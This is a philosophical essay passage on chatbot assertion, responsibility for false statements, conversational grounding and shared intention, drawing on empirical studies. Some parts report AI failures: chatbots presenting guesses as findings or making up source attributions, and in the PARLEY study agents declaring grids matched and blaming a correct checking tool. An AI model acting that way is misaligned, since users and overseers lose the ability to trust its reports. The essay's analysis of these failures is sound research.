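Another argument for machine assertion is based on what the hearer gets from the message. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker calls automated announcements "fake testimony", but concedes that a traveller who learns that a machine is announcing the departure times still has the same basis for believing them. Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, ask why an announcement over an airport loudspeaker should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does. In both cases, the message has the same function, seems the same to the traveller, and gives her knowledge in the same way.

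In 2020, Freiman and Miller called the computer's announcement a quasi-assertion. For an output to count as one, the machine's makers must have designed it to produce something that closely resembles testimony, and the output must meet a standard of accuracy like the one for human testimony in that setting. Freiman and Miller also listed four differences between people and machines. Two were that machine assertion is never playful or imaginative, and that it follows a script for one context. Language models have largely removed these two, since today's chatbots write stories and change the subject when the user does. The other two are that machines make different kinds of errors from people, and that a machine lacks a human speaker's moral worth.

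The loudspeaker also differs from a chatbot in a way that weakens the argument. An airport or airline is responsible for the departure times, so a traveller who misses a flight can complain to it whether a person or a computer made the announcement. But nobody at the company that developed the chatbot wrote or approved the sentence about the fridge. The loudspeaker example may show only that people can assert things through machines. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, also denies that models pass on knowledge as human speakers do, because in his view this requires a respect for the hearer that models cannot have.

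### Passing the buck

Schlangen accepts that a machine's statement, which he writes as assertion′, can change what people believe just as a human assertion can. A person who asserts something also makes a commitment, which gives the hearer a right to rely on the claim. An assertion′ gives the hearer no such right, because there are no enforceable consequences for the machine if the claim is false. In his view, a commitment must be able to have consequences when it is broken.

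The difference matters when the user repeats the claim. Suppose she tells her flatmate that the fridge isn't to blame, and the flatmate asks how she knows. If an electrician had told her, she could refer the flatmate to the electrician. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg calls this epistemic buck-passing. If she got the claim from a chatbot, she has to defend it herself, and Schlangen worries that people don't expect this.

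He doubts that the obvious remedies would work. A chatbot can name a source for each claim, but if it makes up the attribution, the user is no better off. He thinks false claims do less harm when they are soon tested. The electricity bill is an example, because the kilowatt-hours on the user's two bills may show that a diagnosis is wrong before she pays anyone to act on it.

Schlangen is right that the user cannot rely on a chatbot's word as she could on an electrician's, but she may have other grounds for believing what it says. She can divide €60 by €0.30 herself and confirm the 200 kWh without relying on anyone's word. If she has checked a chatbot's arithmetic many times and found it correct, she also has evidence that it is reliable, as she might for a thermometer.

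Schlangen says his argument applies at least to theories that define assertion by the speaker's commitment or by rules that make an utterance an assertion. Other theories define it as expressing a belief, or as proposing to add something to the common ground, which is what the parties take each other to accept. A chatbot's turn comes closer to assertion on the common-ground account, since the user may well then reason from the 18%. In *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, Marsili argues that machine utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees. That would explain why the disagreement persists. In problem-solving, the commitment theories matter most when a claim turns out to be false, because they concern what the speaker then owes the hearer.

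### Standing as a position

Butlin and Viebahn look for the missing element in the system itself, which would need interests before anyone could sanction it. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, looks instead at the practice in which people use it. He draws on Brandom to argue that communication between people and language models is asymmetric, and he gives three conditions that define the asymmetry:

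- Only the human receiver enforces standards of correctness.
- Only the human participants bear commitments and accountability.
- An output has standing in the exchange only if a human takes it up.

On this view, the user is the only scorekeeper in the conversation about her bill. If she rejects the chatbot's claim about the heater, it counts as a rejected move because she has rejected it. If nobody reads the claim, it has no standing. This largely matches Denis's view that a chatbot can respond to its user without answering for what it says, but Fenoglio also makes a claim about evidence.

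Fenoglio holds that the conditions apply however capable the model becomes. Undertaking a commitment means occupying a position in a practice whose members assess one another. Others can challenge the speaker, sanction her and withdraw her entitlements, and she bears the consequences. He argues that no behaviour can prove that a system occupies such a position. He applies this to a 2025 study in which Jack Lindsey inserted representations of known concepts into models' internal activity and measured the effect on what the models reported about their own states. The models had a limited and unreliable ability to detect the inserted concepts. Fenoglio argues that even reliable self-reports would show only that a state causes a statement, not that the system is accountable for it.

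Many ordinary facts about standing can't be settled by observing behaviour, so it isn't suspicious that evidence about a model's performance can't refute Fenoglio's view. An impostor could run a trial exactly as a judge would. To find out whether someone is a judge, people check the appointment and whether other officials carry out the judgments. Evidence about institutions could likewise count against Fenoglio's view. If a society had a working practice of holding chatbots to their claims, it would be hard to maintain that only humans bear commitments.

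In a passage that Schlangen quotes, Brandom says that a community creates commitments through its practice of treating individuals as committed. Users already ask chatbots for reasons, complain about contradictions and demand corrections. If enough people treat chatbots as committed in this way, Fenoglio has to explain why the chatbots are not committed.

Fenoglio's paper suggests that the two parties must assess each other and that the speaker must bear the consequences. The first requirement does not settle the question by itself, because a chatbot can point out that the user gave a different price three turns earlier. Fenoglio would say that this holds the user to her word only if she accepts that it does. But people also ignore each other's objections, and those objections still have some standing. The second requirement is harder to meet, and it is close to the view of Butlin and Viebahn,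 who also think that a speaker must have something to lose.

Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems the required standing. He rules out only that a model could acquire it by becoming more capable. Schlangen considers making a chatbot a legal person, but objects that legal personhood ultimately rests on the responsibility of natural persons, such as a chief executive. For instance, a law might require each chatbot to have a fund to compensate people it misled. False statements would then have enforceable consequences, but the loss would fall on whoever paid into the fund, unless the chatbot itself had a use for the money.

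### Who answers for a false statement

Suppose the chatbot tells the user that the thermostat in her water heater has failed. She pays a plumber €90, and the plumber finds that the thermostat works. The company that runs the chatbot, the user or the chatbot itself might have to answer for the false statement.

The philosopher Philip Nickel argued in 2013 that ultimate responsibility for artificial speech lies with people or companies, or with nobody. In his example, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She does the talking in the shop, but he is responsible for the request. The daughter is a proxy, and her father is the principal. Green and Michel apply this model to a system that issues traffic fines on behalf of a police department. It would also suit a chatbot that an electricity supplier uses to tell customers its current tariff, because the supplier has adopted such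 statements as its own.

It is much less clear who the principal is when a general-purpose chatbot diagnoses a broken thermostat. Williams and Bayne point out that the output comes from an algorithm with no direct human involvement, and that a blanket endorsement like the police department's covers only a narrow range of uses. They also give an objection from Butlin and Viebahn. A proxy that reads out a script only conveys someone else's assertion, while a chatbot seems to do more. A proxy that is free to interpret the principal's views makes its own assertions about what the principal believes, so it needs the abilities that the proxy view was supposed to make unnecessary.

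Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that the company's responsibility is the wrong kind. A responsibility gap arises when people would normally hold someone responsible but no one is a suitable candidate. Philosophers usually discuss such gaps with self-driving cars and autonomous weapons in mind, where society at large may demand an answer. Assertions and promises, however, create obligations to particular people. Someone who tells a user that her thermostat has failed owes her, not the public, a true statement and a reason for it.

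Löhr imagines a future assistant, Alexa 2.0, that keeps learning in its owner's home. The owner tells it to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. The manual warned that the assistant would make mistakes while it learned, and Amazon's technicians find no defect. Löhr accepts that Amazon answers for purchases made through the assistant, for racist remarks, and for a product that never learns to give correct information. But he thinks it would be inappropriate to blame the company for each particular mistake. Amazon's responsibility for the product can therefore differ from the obligations that come with the assistant's statements, and the proxy view cannot account for the difference.

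This argument is strongest for systems that change while the owner uses them, because the company then has less control over them. It is weaker for the chatbot that misdiagnosed the thermostat, if its developers chose its training and instructions and nobody has retrained it since. They could not have predicted the exact sentence it produced, but they could have foreseen that it would sometimes present a guess as a finding. They can reasonably be asked to answer for that tendency, particularly if they advertise the chatbot as an expert adviser. Löhr could agree and still say that nobody at the company owes the user a reason for this diagnosis.

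He ends by arguing that people must either broaden the notion of responsibility so that some chatbots can bear it, or conclude that chatbots do not really speak. He prefers the first option because he thinks the second would leave people without a language for describing what chatbots do. But on Stone and Stojnić's account, people can already say that a chatbot produced a meaningful sentence that was false. They can also describe such output as Schlangen's assertion′ or Freiman and Miller's quasi-assertion, without treating it as ordinary human speech.

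Broadening responsibility would not solve the practical problem either, because the chatbot's replies don't repay the €90. The chatbot can still do some useful parts of answering for a claim, such as generating an apology, explaining which assumption led to the wrong diagnosis and producing a better one.

That leaves the user. Fenoglio holds that when someone acts on an output, the consequences fall on the humans who endorsed and deployed it. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) argues that machine "assertions" can justify belief or action only where people accept responsibility for them. It also warns against holding individuals responsible for claims they have not asserted. If the user tells her landlord that the thermostat has failed, she is asserting it herself, and the landlord can ask her to defend it. If she only calls the plumber, she may be responsible for not checking first,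 but she hasn't asserted the diagnosis to anyone. Unless the company has committed to standing behind such statements, it is hard to name anyone who owes her a defence of the diagnosis.

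## How a person and a chatbot come to understand each other

A user can challenge a diagnosis only if she knows what the chatbot meant by it, and the diagnosis helps her only if it concerns the problem she has. When people talk, they make sure they understand each other in many small ways, such as saying "right", repeating a number back, or asking "which one?". Researchers call this way of building common ground "grounding".

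### Presentation, acceptance and repair

Herbert Clark and Edward Schaefer gave the standard account of grounding in 1989. In their view, a contribution to a conversation has two phases. In the presentation phase, the speaker offers a sentence for the other person to consider. In the acceptance phase, the other person gives evidence of having understood it. The contribution is complete only when both believe that the hearer has understood well enough for their current purposes. Someone who reads out an account number therefore waits to hear it repeated, which isn't necessary after a remark about the weather.

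Clark and Schaefer ranked the ways a hearer can show she has understood, roughly from weak to strong. She can keep paying attention, take a relevant next turn, acknowledge the remark ("I see"), demonstrate what she has understood, or repeat the speaker's words.

Suppose the chatbot asks the user with the high electricity bill, "What is your tariff?", meaning the price per kilowatt-hour. She replies, "The standard one." Her reply is a relevant next turn, but it shows she took "tariff" to mean the name of her plan. The chatbot should repair the misunderstanding by saying it meant the price per kilowatt-hour on this month's bill. She finds €0.38. The chatbot can accept her answer by repeating the figure and asking whether last month's bill shows €0.30. She confirms that it does.

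This changes the problem. At these prices, she used about 368 kWh this month and 267 last month, an increase of about 102 kWh instead of 200. The fridge's 36 kWh now account for about a third of the increase. If the chatbot had taken "the standard one" to confirm the old price, it would still be trying to explain another 164 kWh, when only about 66 are unexplained.

*Conversational Grounding* (2024) describes David Traum's finer breakdown of these moves, which includes initiating, acknowledging, repairing and requesting a repair. In this scheme, a repair corrects how the hearer interprets a remark and does not cover a change to something the parties had already understood. So when the user said earlier that her price came from an old contract, she was not making a repair. The chatbot had understood the figure she gave, but the figure was wrong.

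Repetition is weaker evidence of understanding from a chatbot than from a person. The chatbot has the transcript in its input, so it can copy "€0.38" from it and still use €0.30 in the next calculation. The user learns more from a recalculated total, which she can check against the price she gave.

Clark and Schaefer's definition also requires both parties to believe that the hearer has understood. If chatbots have no beliefs, they can't complete a contribution in this full sense. But anyone can observe whether a chatbot asks what "standard" means before going on, and researchers have measured how often chatbots ask such questions.

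### How often chatbots check

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, compared models with people at the same points in the same conversations. They sampled 100 conversations from each of three collections, which covered emotional support, English lessons and appeals for donations. Whenever the supporter, teacher or persuader was due to speak, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then labelled the human and model messages for clarifying questions, follow-up questions and bare acknowledgements.

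The model's messages were on average 77.5% less likely to contain one of these acts. In the emotional-support conversations, 28% of the human messages asked a follow-up question, compared with 11% of the model's. People asked for clarification in 3% of messages, and GPT-3.5 never did. When the researchers instructed it to ask where necessary, it asked follow-up questions in 42% of messages. This was more often than people did, but still often at different points in the conversation.

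Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied logs of real conversations with chatbots that ran on OpenAI models. They used GPT-4o-mini to label each turn, and they note that the labels do not imply that a model genuinely understands anything. Users clarified something in 6% of their turns, and chatbots did so in 2% of theirs. Users asked roughly 16 times as many follow-up questions as the chatbots did. In 45% of their turns, the chatbots gave more than the user had reasonably asked for. This can cover several readings of an unclear request without asking the user which one they meant.

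The comparison between 6% and 2% is less informative than it seems, because users and assistants have different jobs in a conversation. The researchers also looked at dialogues in which a person played the assistant, and these human assistants also asked for clarification in only 2% of turns. Users corrected misunderstandings more often with chatbots, in 18% of their turns compared with 3% with the human assistants. The tasks differed between the collections, which may explain part of this gap.

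Communication problems also tended to persist. In one set of logs, users corrected or reworded a request in the first turn of 12% of conversations, but after one such turn, they did so again in the next 30% of the time. Early misunderstandings may cause later ones, or some requests may be difficult from start to finish.

To compare models directly, the same researchers built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 opening requests in the logs. They trained a model to predict from a request whether the user would later have to correct, clarify or follow up. For those requests, a chatbot's first reply counted as correct only if it asked a suitable question. For the rest, it counted as correct only if it didn't ask one. Seven models from 2025 or earlier averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from random choice. They were right in 96% of cases that needed no question and in about 2% of those that did.

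The low scores partly reflect what the test counts as correct. For example, a short list of common causes would be a sensible reply to "What causes tailbone pain?", but the correct answer on the test is a clarifying question. The scores therefore show that these models rarely asked first, but not that asking first would always have been better.

### Problems that arrive in pieces

Asking too few questions would matter less if chatbots revised their answers properly once the missing facts came in. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested this by splitting complete instructions into pieces. In one puzzle, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long Jay will need, then supplies one fact per turn. If the melting comes last, a model may already have answered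 "three hours" and must revise this to five, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour.

The researchers tested 15 models on 600 instructions, which covered programming, database queries, software commands, arithmetic, summaries and table captions. GPT-4o-mini played the user. Across more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average performance was about 90% when the models received the whole instruction at once and 65% when it came in pieces. (The paper gives the average relative loss as 39% in its abstract and 35% under a figure.) The models kept 95% of their original performance when all the pieces arrived together as a list, so rewording was not the main cause of the drop.

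Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times to find out whether the models had become less able or less reliable. They compared a good run, at the 90th percentile of scores, with a bad one, at the 10th. Good runs scored 16% lower on average than good runs with complete instructions. The gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 percentage points. The models could often still solve the problem, but their success depended heavily on the particular conversation.

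The researchers traced this to several behaviors. Models filled in missing details with assumptions, gave a full answer too early, and then relied on that answer when new facts arrived. They also gave too little weight to facts from the middle of the conversation. Two models that reason at length before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Their replies were a third longer, which left more room for assumptions.

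Repeating the facts helped somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 59% when the facts came one by one and 65% when every message also repeated the earlier ones. It averaged 77% when a final message restated everything, and 91% when a single opening message gave all the facts. A user who has all her figures by the tenth turn would therefore do well to start a new conversation with all of them in the first message.

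The simulated user differed from a real one in ways that could have made the measured losses too small or too large. It eventually supplied all the necessary facts, which a real user may not, and Laban and colleagues think the real losses are probably larger. But a real user might object when the answer "three hours" leaves out the melting, whereas the simulated user was only meant to supply the next fact.

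Newer models may also lose less than these did. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) still treat the loss as a problem to solve, but dispute its cause. They attribute it to a gap between what the user intends and how the model interprets it, and report a method that substantially reduces the loss across several models. Their explanation fits the earlier finding that the models' best runs lost relatively little.

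### Rewarding a question for what follows it

Miehling and colleagues saw a pressure to answer in training on human ratings. That pressure could explain these habits, especially when raters judge one reply at a time. A reply that blames the water heater looks more helpful than one that asks for the kilowatt-hours on both bills, because the rater never sees the next turn, where the user's figures might rule out the heater.

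The earlier study by Shaikh and colleagues supports this explanation. In UltraFeedback, a set of machine-generated preferences used to train models, 14% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18% of the rejected ones. As the researchers trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on these preferences, the points at which it asked or acknowledged something matched people's choices less and less. Models that other researchers had trained on human preferences showed similar declines. The training on example conversations that preceded preference training had no clear effect.

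Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, changed the reward so that it counts later turns. Let *h* be the conversation so far, *m* a possible reply, *g* the user's goal and *f* a possible continuation. The reward for the reply is

MR(*m* | *h*, *g*) = E[*R*\*(*h*, *m*, *f* | *g*)],

where E is the average over possible continuations and *R*\* is the score of the whole conversation. The score rises when the conversation achieves the user's goal and falls as the user has more text to read and write. It also includes a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation is. Collecting many continuations from real users would cost too much, so a language model plays the user, and the method looks only a few turns ahead.

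Suppose the chatbot gains 1 point for correctly diagnosing the bill and loses 0.1 for each turn it takes. If an immediate guess is right half the time and ends the conversation, it scores 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 on average. A question about the kilowatt-hours scores −0.1 on its own, since it offers no diagnosis. But if her answer leads to a correct diagnosis nine times in ten, the two turns together average 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so asking first is better than guessing immediately.

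Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in this way and tested it with simulated users on document editing, programming and mathematics. Its task scores were on average 18.5% higher than those of the original model instructed to ask questions, a relative gain from a low base. Accuracy on hard mathematics problems rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, and the share of programs that passed their tests rose from 11% to 13%. A language model also rated the conversations as 46% more interactive, but the training had rewarded a similar rating.

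The researchers then asked 201 people to write a document with one of the assistants. The new training increased satisfaction by 17.6%, and people spent 10.4% less time than with the original model. This is better evidence that the questions helped, though it covers only writing tasks and a small model.

The trained model also asked some unnecessary questions. On a separate set of questions about texts, it asked for clarification for 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16% for the original model. But it answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%. One participant complained that it had asked for information it already had. A clarifying question takes up one of the user's turns, so it is worth asking only if different answers would change what the chatbot does next.

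### Rules for asking, and partners who see different things

Developers can also give a model explicit rules for when to ask. In *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration*, Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) used Grice's maxims, which describe what speakers should contribute, to check the instructions a model receives. In their game, a person wants a gem behind locked doors and tells a GPT-4 agent which keys to fetch. An instruction breaks Quantity if it leaves out a necessary detail, Quality if it mentions a key that doesn't exist, Relation if it has nothing to do with the gem, and Manner if it is ambiguous. The agent supplies a missing detail itself and asks for clarification in the other cases.

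On 55 instructions, the agent with these rules got 95% of the required actions right, compared with 75% for the same agent without them. In one case, the person asked for "the red keys" on a grid with three red keys and two red doors. The agent with the rules fetched two keys, while the other fetched only one. The sample was small, and the lead author scored the results. The agent also had a full description of the grid, so it could fill in what an instruction had left out. The chatbot discussing the bill has no comparable way to find out that a price is out of date.

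Hernandez and Wilson (2026), in *PARLEY*, studied partners who each have only part of the information or only some of the tools. Both partners were copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and no person took part. They had to solve four kinds of puzzle by exchanging messages. In one puzzle, one agent could see a map with obstacles but could not move, and the other could move but could not see the map. The user and chatbot divide the work similarly, since she can read the meter and it can do the calculations.

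The pairs solved 60.5% of 400 puzzles. They did best at finding differences between two versions of a scene (80%) and worst at reproducing a sequence of abstract symbols that only one partner could see (34%). People have scored higher on some related tasks in other studies, but those tasks differed too much for a direct comparison.

Many of the failures occurred after the agents had received the information they needed. GPT-4o, which was used to identify errors, flagged a failure to use feedback in 78.5% of the unsuccessful conversations and 21.5% of the successful ones. One pair submitted a sequence of symbols, was told that two were wrong, tried another sequence, and then submitted the first one again.

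In another puzzle, a checking tool reported one remaining difference between the agents' grid and the target. Both agents declared that the grids matched and blamed the tool. They had established common ground in the sense that each accepted what the other said, but they had agreed on something false. Grounding lets the parties confirm that they mean the same thing, but they still have to check whether what they agreed on is true.

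Hernandez and Wilson then instructed the agents to treat their guesses as hypotheses, never to resubmit a rejected answer, and to confirm shared understanding before proceeding. The agents succeeded in 70.5% of 200 further conversations. Success rose on all four puzzles, though no increase was statistically significant on its own. The result may not apply to a person working with a chatbot, because two copies of a model are likely to make similar mistakes, and a person might notice sooner that an answer had already failed.

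### When an understanding goes out of date

In work that lasts for weeks, an understanding that was once correct can become wrong. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) examines projects in which people and AI agents rely on stored goals, plans and notes. It describes a cycle in which a team builds a shared understanding, acts on it, drifts away from it and has to rebuild it.

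The evidence comes from studies of two teams and from the researchers' own experience. In a scientific team, an agent asked structured questions one at a time before it began an analysis. Three team members gave three different answers to one question, which revealed a disagreement they could settle before any code depended on it. But the team's stored notes often left out the reasons for its decisions, so neither the agents nor absent colleagues could use them. In the researchers' own project, agents consulted written goals first, even though the team's thinking often changed without the goals being updated.

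Constant checking would take too much effort, so Lindley and colleagues suggest rebuilding a shared understanding at what they call consequential moments, when someone is about to act on information that may be out of date and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to other people's work. The researchers have not yet tested this framework. They studied four members of the scientific team, seven members of a machine-learning research group, and, as a third case, their own project.

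Their suggestion also suits a single user whose chatbot keeps notes between conversations. If she comes back after a month, the notes may still contain the price of €0.30. An old price does little harm in a rough estimate, but the chatbot should ask for the price and the kilowatt-hours on her latest bill before she pays a plumber to look at the water heater.

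## Can a chatbot share an aim with its user?

A user and a chatbot can agree on every figure in her electricity bill without sharing an aim. She wants to find out why she is paying €60 more. It is doubtful whether the chatbot wants anything, and the company that runs it wants customers. If solving a problem together requires a shared aim as well as shared information, whether she and the chatbot can do so depends on what sharing an aim involves.

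Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, adapts an example from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert. Two friends walk together down Fifth Avenue, and a stranger happens to walk alongside them. All three keep roughly the same pace and avoid bumping into each other, but only the friends are walking together. Coordination alone does not make an activity shared, so a chatbot that coordinates its replies closely with the user's messages is not necessarily sharing an activity with the user.

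### Five conditions

Michael Bratman thinks the friends differ from the stranger because they share an intention. In his account, intentions are parts of plans. Someone who intends to visit her sister next month has to find a way of getting there, rules out trips that would clash with the visit, and doesn't reopen the question without new information. A shared intention consists of several people's individual intentions, connected in the right way. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, gives five conditions, using two people who plan a trip to Boston:

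1. Each intends that the two of them travel to Boston.
2. Each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention, which rules out throwing the other person into the boot of a car.
3. Each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other along the way.
4. Each keeps the intention if, and only if, the other does, other things being equal.
5. All of this is largely out in the open between them.

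Bratman claims only that these conditions are enough for a shared intention, and he allows that other psychological mechanisms could also be enough. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, notes that Bratman's earlier account of "shared cooperative activity" also included a commitment to mutual support, such as one traveller helping the other with the luggage.

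In the conversation about the bill, the chatbot responds to the user as the third condition requires. When she finds that her price is €0.38, it recalculates, and when it asks for the kilowatt-hours, she looks them up. Their plans can also fit together. If she can't read the meter until Friday, the chatbot can begin with the tariff, which she can check today. It can also help her do her part by explaining where the bill shows her consumption.

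It is harder to say whether the chatbot *intends* any of this. Suppose it proposes to compare the kilowatt-hours first and then look at the water heater. If its later replies follow this order, the written plan partly functions as an intention, because it sets the next step and rules out calling a plumber too soon. But an intention should also change in response to new information, and the models that Laban and colleagues tested often relied on an early answer after new facts had undermined it. The chatbot therefore meets the first condition only in function, and not reliably.

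The second condition may also fail on the user's side. If she regards the chatbot as something like a calculator, she intends to find the cause by using it, and her plan doesn't include any intention of the chatbot's. If she regards it as a partner, her intention has the right form, but the chatbot may have no intention for hers to connect with. It can assign her a part in its plan and wait for her figures, so again it meets the condition at most functionally.

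It fails the fourth condition, because the dependence runs mainly one way. The chatbot stops working on the bill as soon as the user asks for a birthday poem instead, but she can carry on without it by using another chatbot or a pocket calculator. Bratman's travellers might depend on each other because the trip is no fun alone, because each needs the other's help, or because they have exchanged promises. The user may need the chatbot's help, but the chatbot has no project of its own that requires hers.

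It also fails the fifth condition when the developer hides its instructions. The transcript shows much of what the user is trying to do, but she can't see what the developer has told the chatbot to do or what the chatbot's training rewarded.

Bratman also limits his 2008 account to activities in which nobody has authority over the others. He includes ordinary conversation but excludes conducted orchestras and conversations in which a language teacher guides a novice. The user directs the chatbot much as a conductor directs an orchestra, although she may defer to it on the arithmetic. Even if the chatbot met all five conditions, their work together would differ from the activities Bratman set out to explain.

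### Leaving without permission

In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert (2022) argues that acting together requires a joint commitment, not just intentions that fit together. On her view, people who act together have obligations to one another, and none of them may leave early without the others' agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes her example of Jack and Sue walking together, in which Sue is entitled to rebuke Jack if he walks too fast for her to keep up. Gilbert also holds that a joint commitment comes into force only when everyone expresses readiness for it, and that nobody can cancel it alone.

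A chatbot fails this test too. The user can shut her laptop in the middle of the diagnosis without asking the chatbot's permission. The chatbot could remind her that she had promised to find last month's bill, but she would be no more obliged to heed it than to heed an alarm clock. If the service cut her off, she might have a complaint against the company because she had paid for it, but the chatbot would not have broken a commitment to her.

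This failure matters less if Gilbert's test is too strict for people. Bratman gives the example of two admirers of Ayn Rand, the novelist and advocate of self-interest, who sing a duet after telling each other "no obligations". They still seem to be singing together. He also doubts that partners in an atrocity owe each other continued help. Gilbert replies that she means a special, non-moral kind of obligation, which holds even when one partner has coerced the other. But many find the ban on leaving without the other's consent too strong, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. The duet suggests that they are right, at least about small joint activities. If so, a user and a chatbot could share an aim even though the user is free to leave, but doubts about the chatbot's intentions remain a problem.

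### Closing the tab

Almotahari also considers how people leave conversations, and he draws a stronger conclusion, that chatbots can neither cooperate in conversation nor assert anything. His argument depends on what he calls discursive respect. Following the philosopher Stephen Darwall, he understands respect as a disposition to give something its proper weight in deciding what to do, and to act accordingly. A speaker has discursive respect if she is disposed to treat her partner's conversational goal in this way. The argument has six steps:

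1. Being a cooperative speaker requires discursive respect.
2. Present-day language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. Making an assertion requires the ability to pass on knowledge as people do when an assertion succeeds in the standard way.
5. That ability requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker.
6. So present-day language models cannot make assertions.

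He supports the second step with an argument about fairness. When the success of a joint activity depends on cooperation, anyone who benefits from a partner's respect without returning it is free-riding. Anyone who receives discursive respect therefore has a duty to return it. Almotahari imagines asking a stranger at a railway station whether she needs help, then interrupting her answer to say that he was only curious, which would wrong her. But a user who closes the tab while a chatbot is replying owes it neither an apology nor an explanation. Almotahari infers that the chatbot has no discursive respect for the user, since otherwise the user would have to return it.

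Almotahari suggests that the difference lies in vulnerability. Disrespect in conversation can make a person feel small, and he thinks present-day models can't suffer this kind of harm. Some people do feel they should be polite to chatbots. He compares them to players who feel uncomfortable about hurting a virtual dog, though they know it isn't real.

He considers three replies:

- **Quasi-respect.** A chatbot might have a state that does the work of respect without being a human attitude. Almotahari answers that such a state would then also create a duty to return it, and users have no such duty.
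- **Young children.** Adults can show discursive respect to very young children without expecting any back, and small children seem to make assertions. He answers that the adult acts as a caretaker, so the unequal effort is not unfair. Children assert things in the everyday sense of the word, but they pass on knowledge in a different way from cooperative speakers.
- **Reliable signalling.** A sufficiently accurate model could pass on knowledge whether or not it respects anyone. Almotahari accepts this, and says it would support his view if models informed people roughly as macaques' signals inform other macaques.

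A user can close the tab without wronging the chatbot, but it is doubtful that this shows the chatbot has no disposition to help her. A chatbot that always asked for the figure it needed, left out what the user didn't need, and corrected its mistakes would have a stable disposition to serve her conversational goal. Yet if it had no interests, she would owe it nothing. Walking out on a human partner wrongs that person because they have put effort into the conversation and can be hurt. The chatbot loses nothing when the tab closes, so the user isn't free-riding on it.

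Almotahari could reply that a disposition counts as respect only if others have to return it. But he supports the first step by arguing that speakers who follow Grice's Cooperative Principle thereby satisfy the definition of discursive respect, and a chatbot without interests might follow that principle. If respect also requires vulnerability, he needs a further reason to think that cooperation requires vulnerability too. His reason is that conversation resembles a contract, and he quotes Grice's remark that he had been attracted to this idea. Grice went on to say, however, that too many kinds of exchange, such as letter-writing, do not fit it comfortably.

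The argument would also have the strange consequence that a chatbot might become a cooperative speaker if developers made it vulnerable to disrespect but left its answers unchanged, although users would get no better help. The argument is close to Butlin and Viebahn's view that an asserter must have something to lose, and both raise the question of what vulnerability adds to the conversation.

Almotahari offers more direct support for the second step. He says even enthusiasts accept that models are trained to produce plausible continuations, regardless of whether they are true. That describes a model's initial training on text, but it is less convincing where developers have also rewarded correct answers.

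The last three steps of Almotahari's argument depend heavily on his definition of assertion. He reserves the word for speech whose function is to pass on knowledge directly as part of a joint inquiry, and admits that this is partly a decision about terms. A chatbot that can't cooperate therefore can't assert, by definition, but the definition leaves open whether chatbots can cooperate. His conclusion does not follow if "assertion" is used in the everyday sense, which covers any broadly declarative speech.

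Almotahari also argues that this conclusion casts doubt on whether models understand language. Someone who understands winning at chess knows how to choose moves in order to win. Likewise, he says, someone who understands what it is for an English sentence to be true knows how to use truth as a guide to what to assert. If models can't do this because they lack discursive respect, it is hard to see how they know what a sentence means. He presents this as a challenge rather than a proof, and it is no stronger than his case that models lack discursive respect. A system that withdraws a false figure because the evidence contradicts it seems to use truth as a guide to some extent, whether or not anyone can hurt it.

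The remaining part of Almotahari's argument concerns the user's reasons for believing the chatbot. If an electrician cares about getting the diagnosis right for her, she has a reason to believe him, and she can't assume that the chatbot cares in this way. But Almotahari accepts that people can learn from an uncooperative speaker when they have independent evidence that the speaker is reliable.

### Junior participants

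In *Quasi-Sociality*, Strasser and Schwitzgebel (2023) explore frameworks for interactions that fall between tool use and proper social interaction. They discuss the possibility that future language models might be "junior participants" in asymmetric joint actions, where the participants contribute to the same outcome but do not meet the same conditions.

In *The AI-Stance*, Strasser and Wilby make a fuller case for such a middle position. They reject two common reasons for excluding machines. The first, from Donald Davidson, is that intentional action requires a large, coherent network of beliefs and desires. Strasser and Wilby reply that infants and some animals seem to act jointly with others without such a network. The second, from John Searle, is that intentionality is a biological phenomenon. They reply that biological agency may be only one of several possible kinds.

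Young children also raise a difficulty for Bratman's account. *Pacherie's Objection to Bratman on Shared Intention*, a lecture page, quotes Elisabeth Pacherie's doubt that all joint action requires the sophisticated thoughts about other minds that his account appears to require. Bratman can answer that these thoughts may be implicit, and that he never claimed his conditions were necessary. Both answers allow for a less demanding kind of joint action.

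On this middle view, the user and the chatbot could jointly diagnose the bill even though she alone sets the aim, decides when they have reached it, and answers for what she does next. The chatbot would be junior in standing, even if it is much better at arithmetic. Strasser and Wilby accept that artificial systems are not full moral agents, so they argue for dividing moral responsibility unequally as well. They recommend an "AI-stance", which treats a system as acting on intentional and rational patterns within the domain it was designed for, without treating it as a person.

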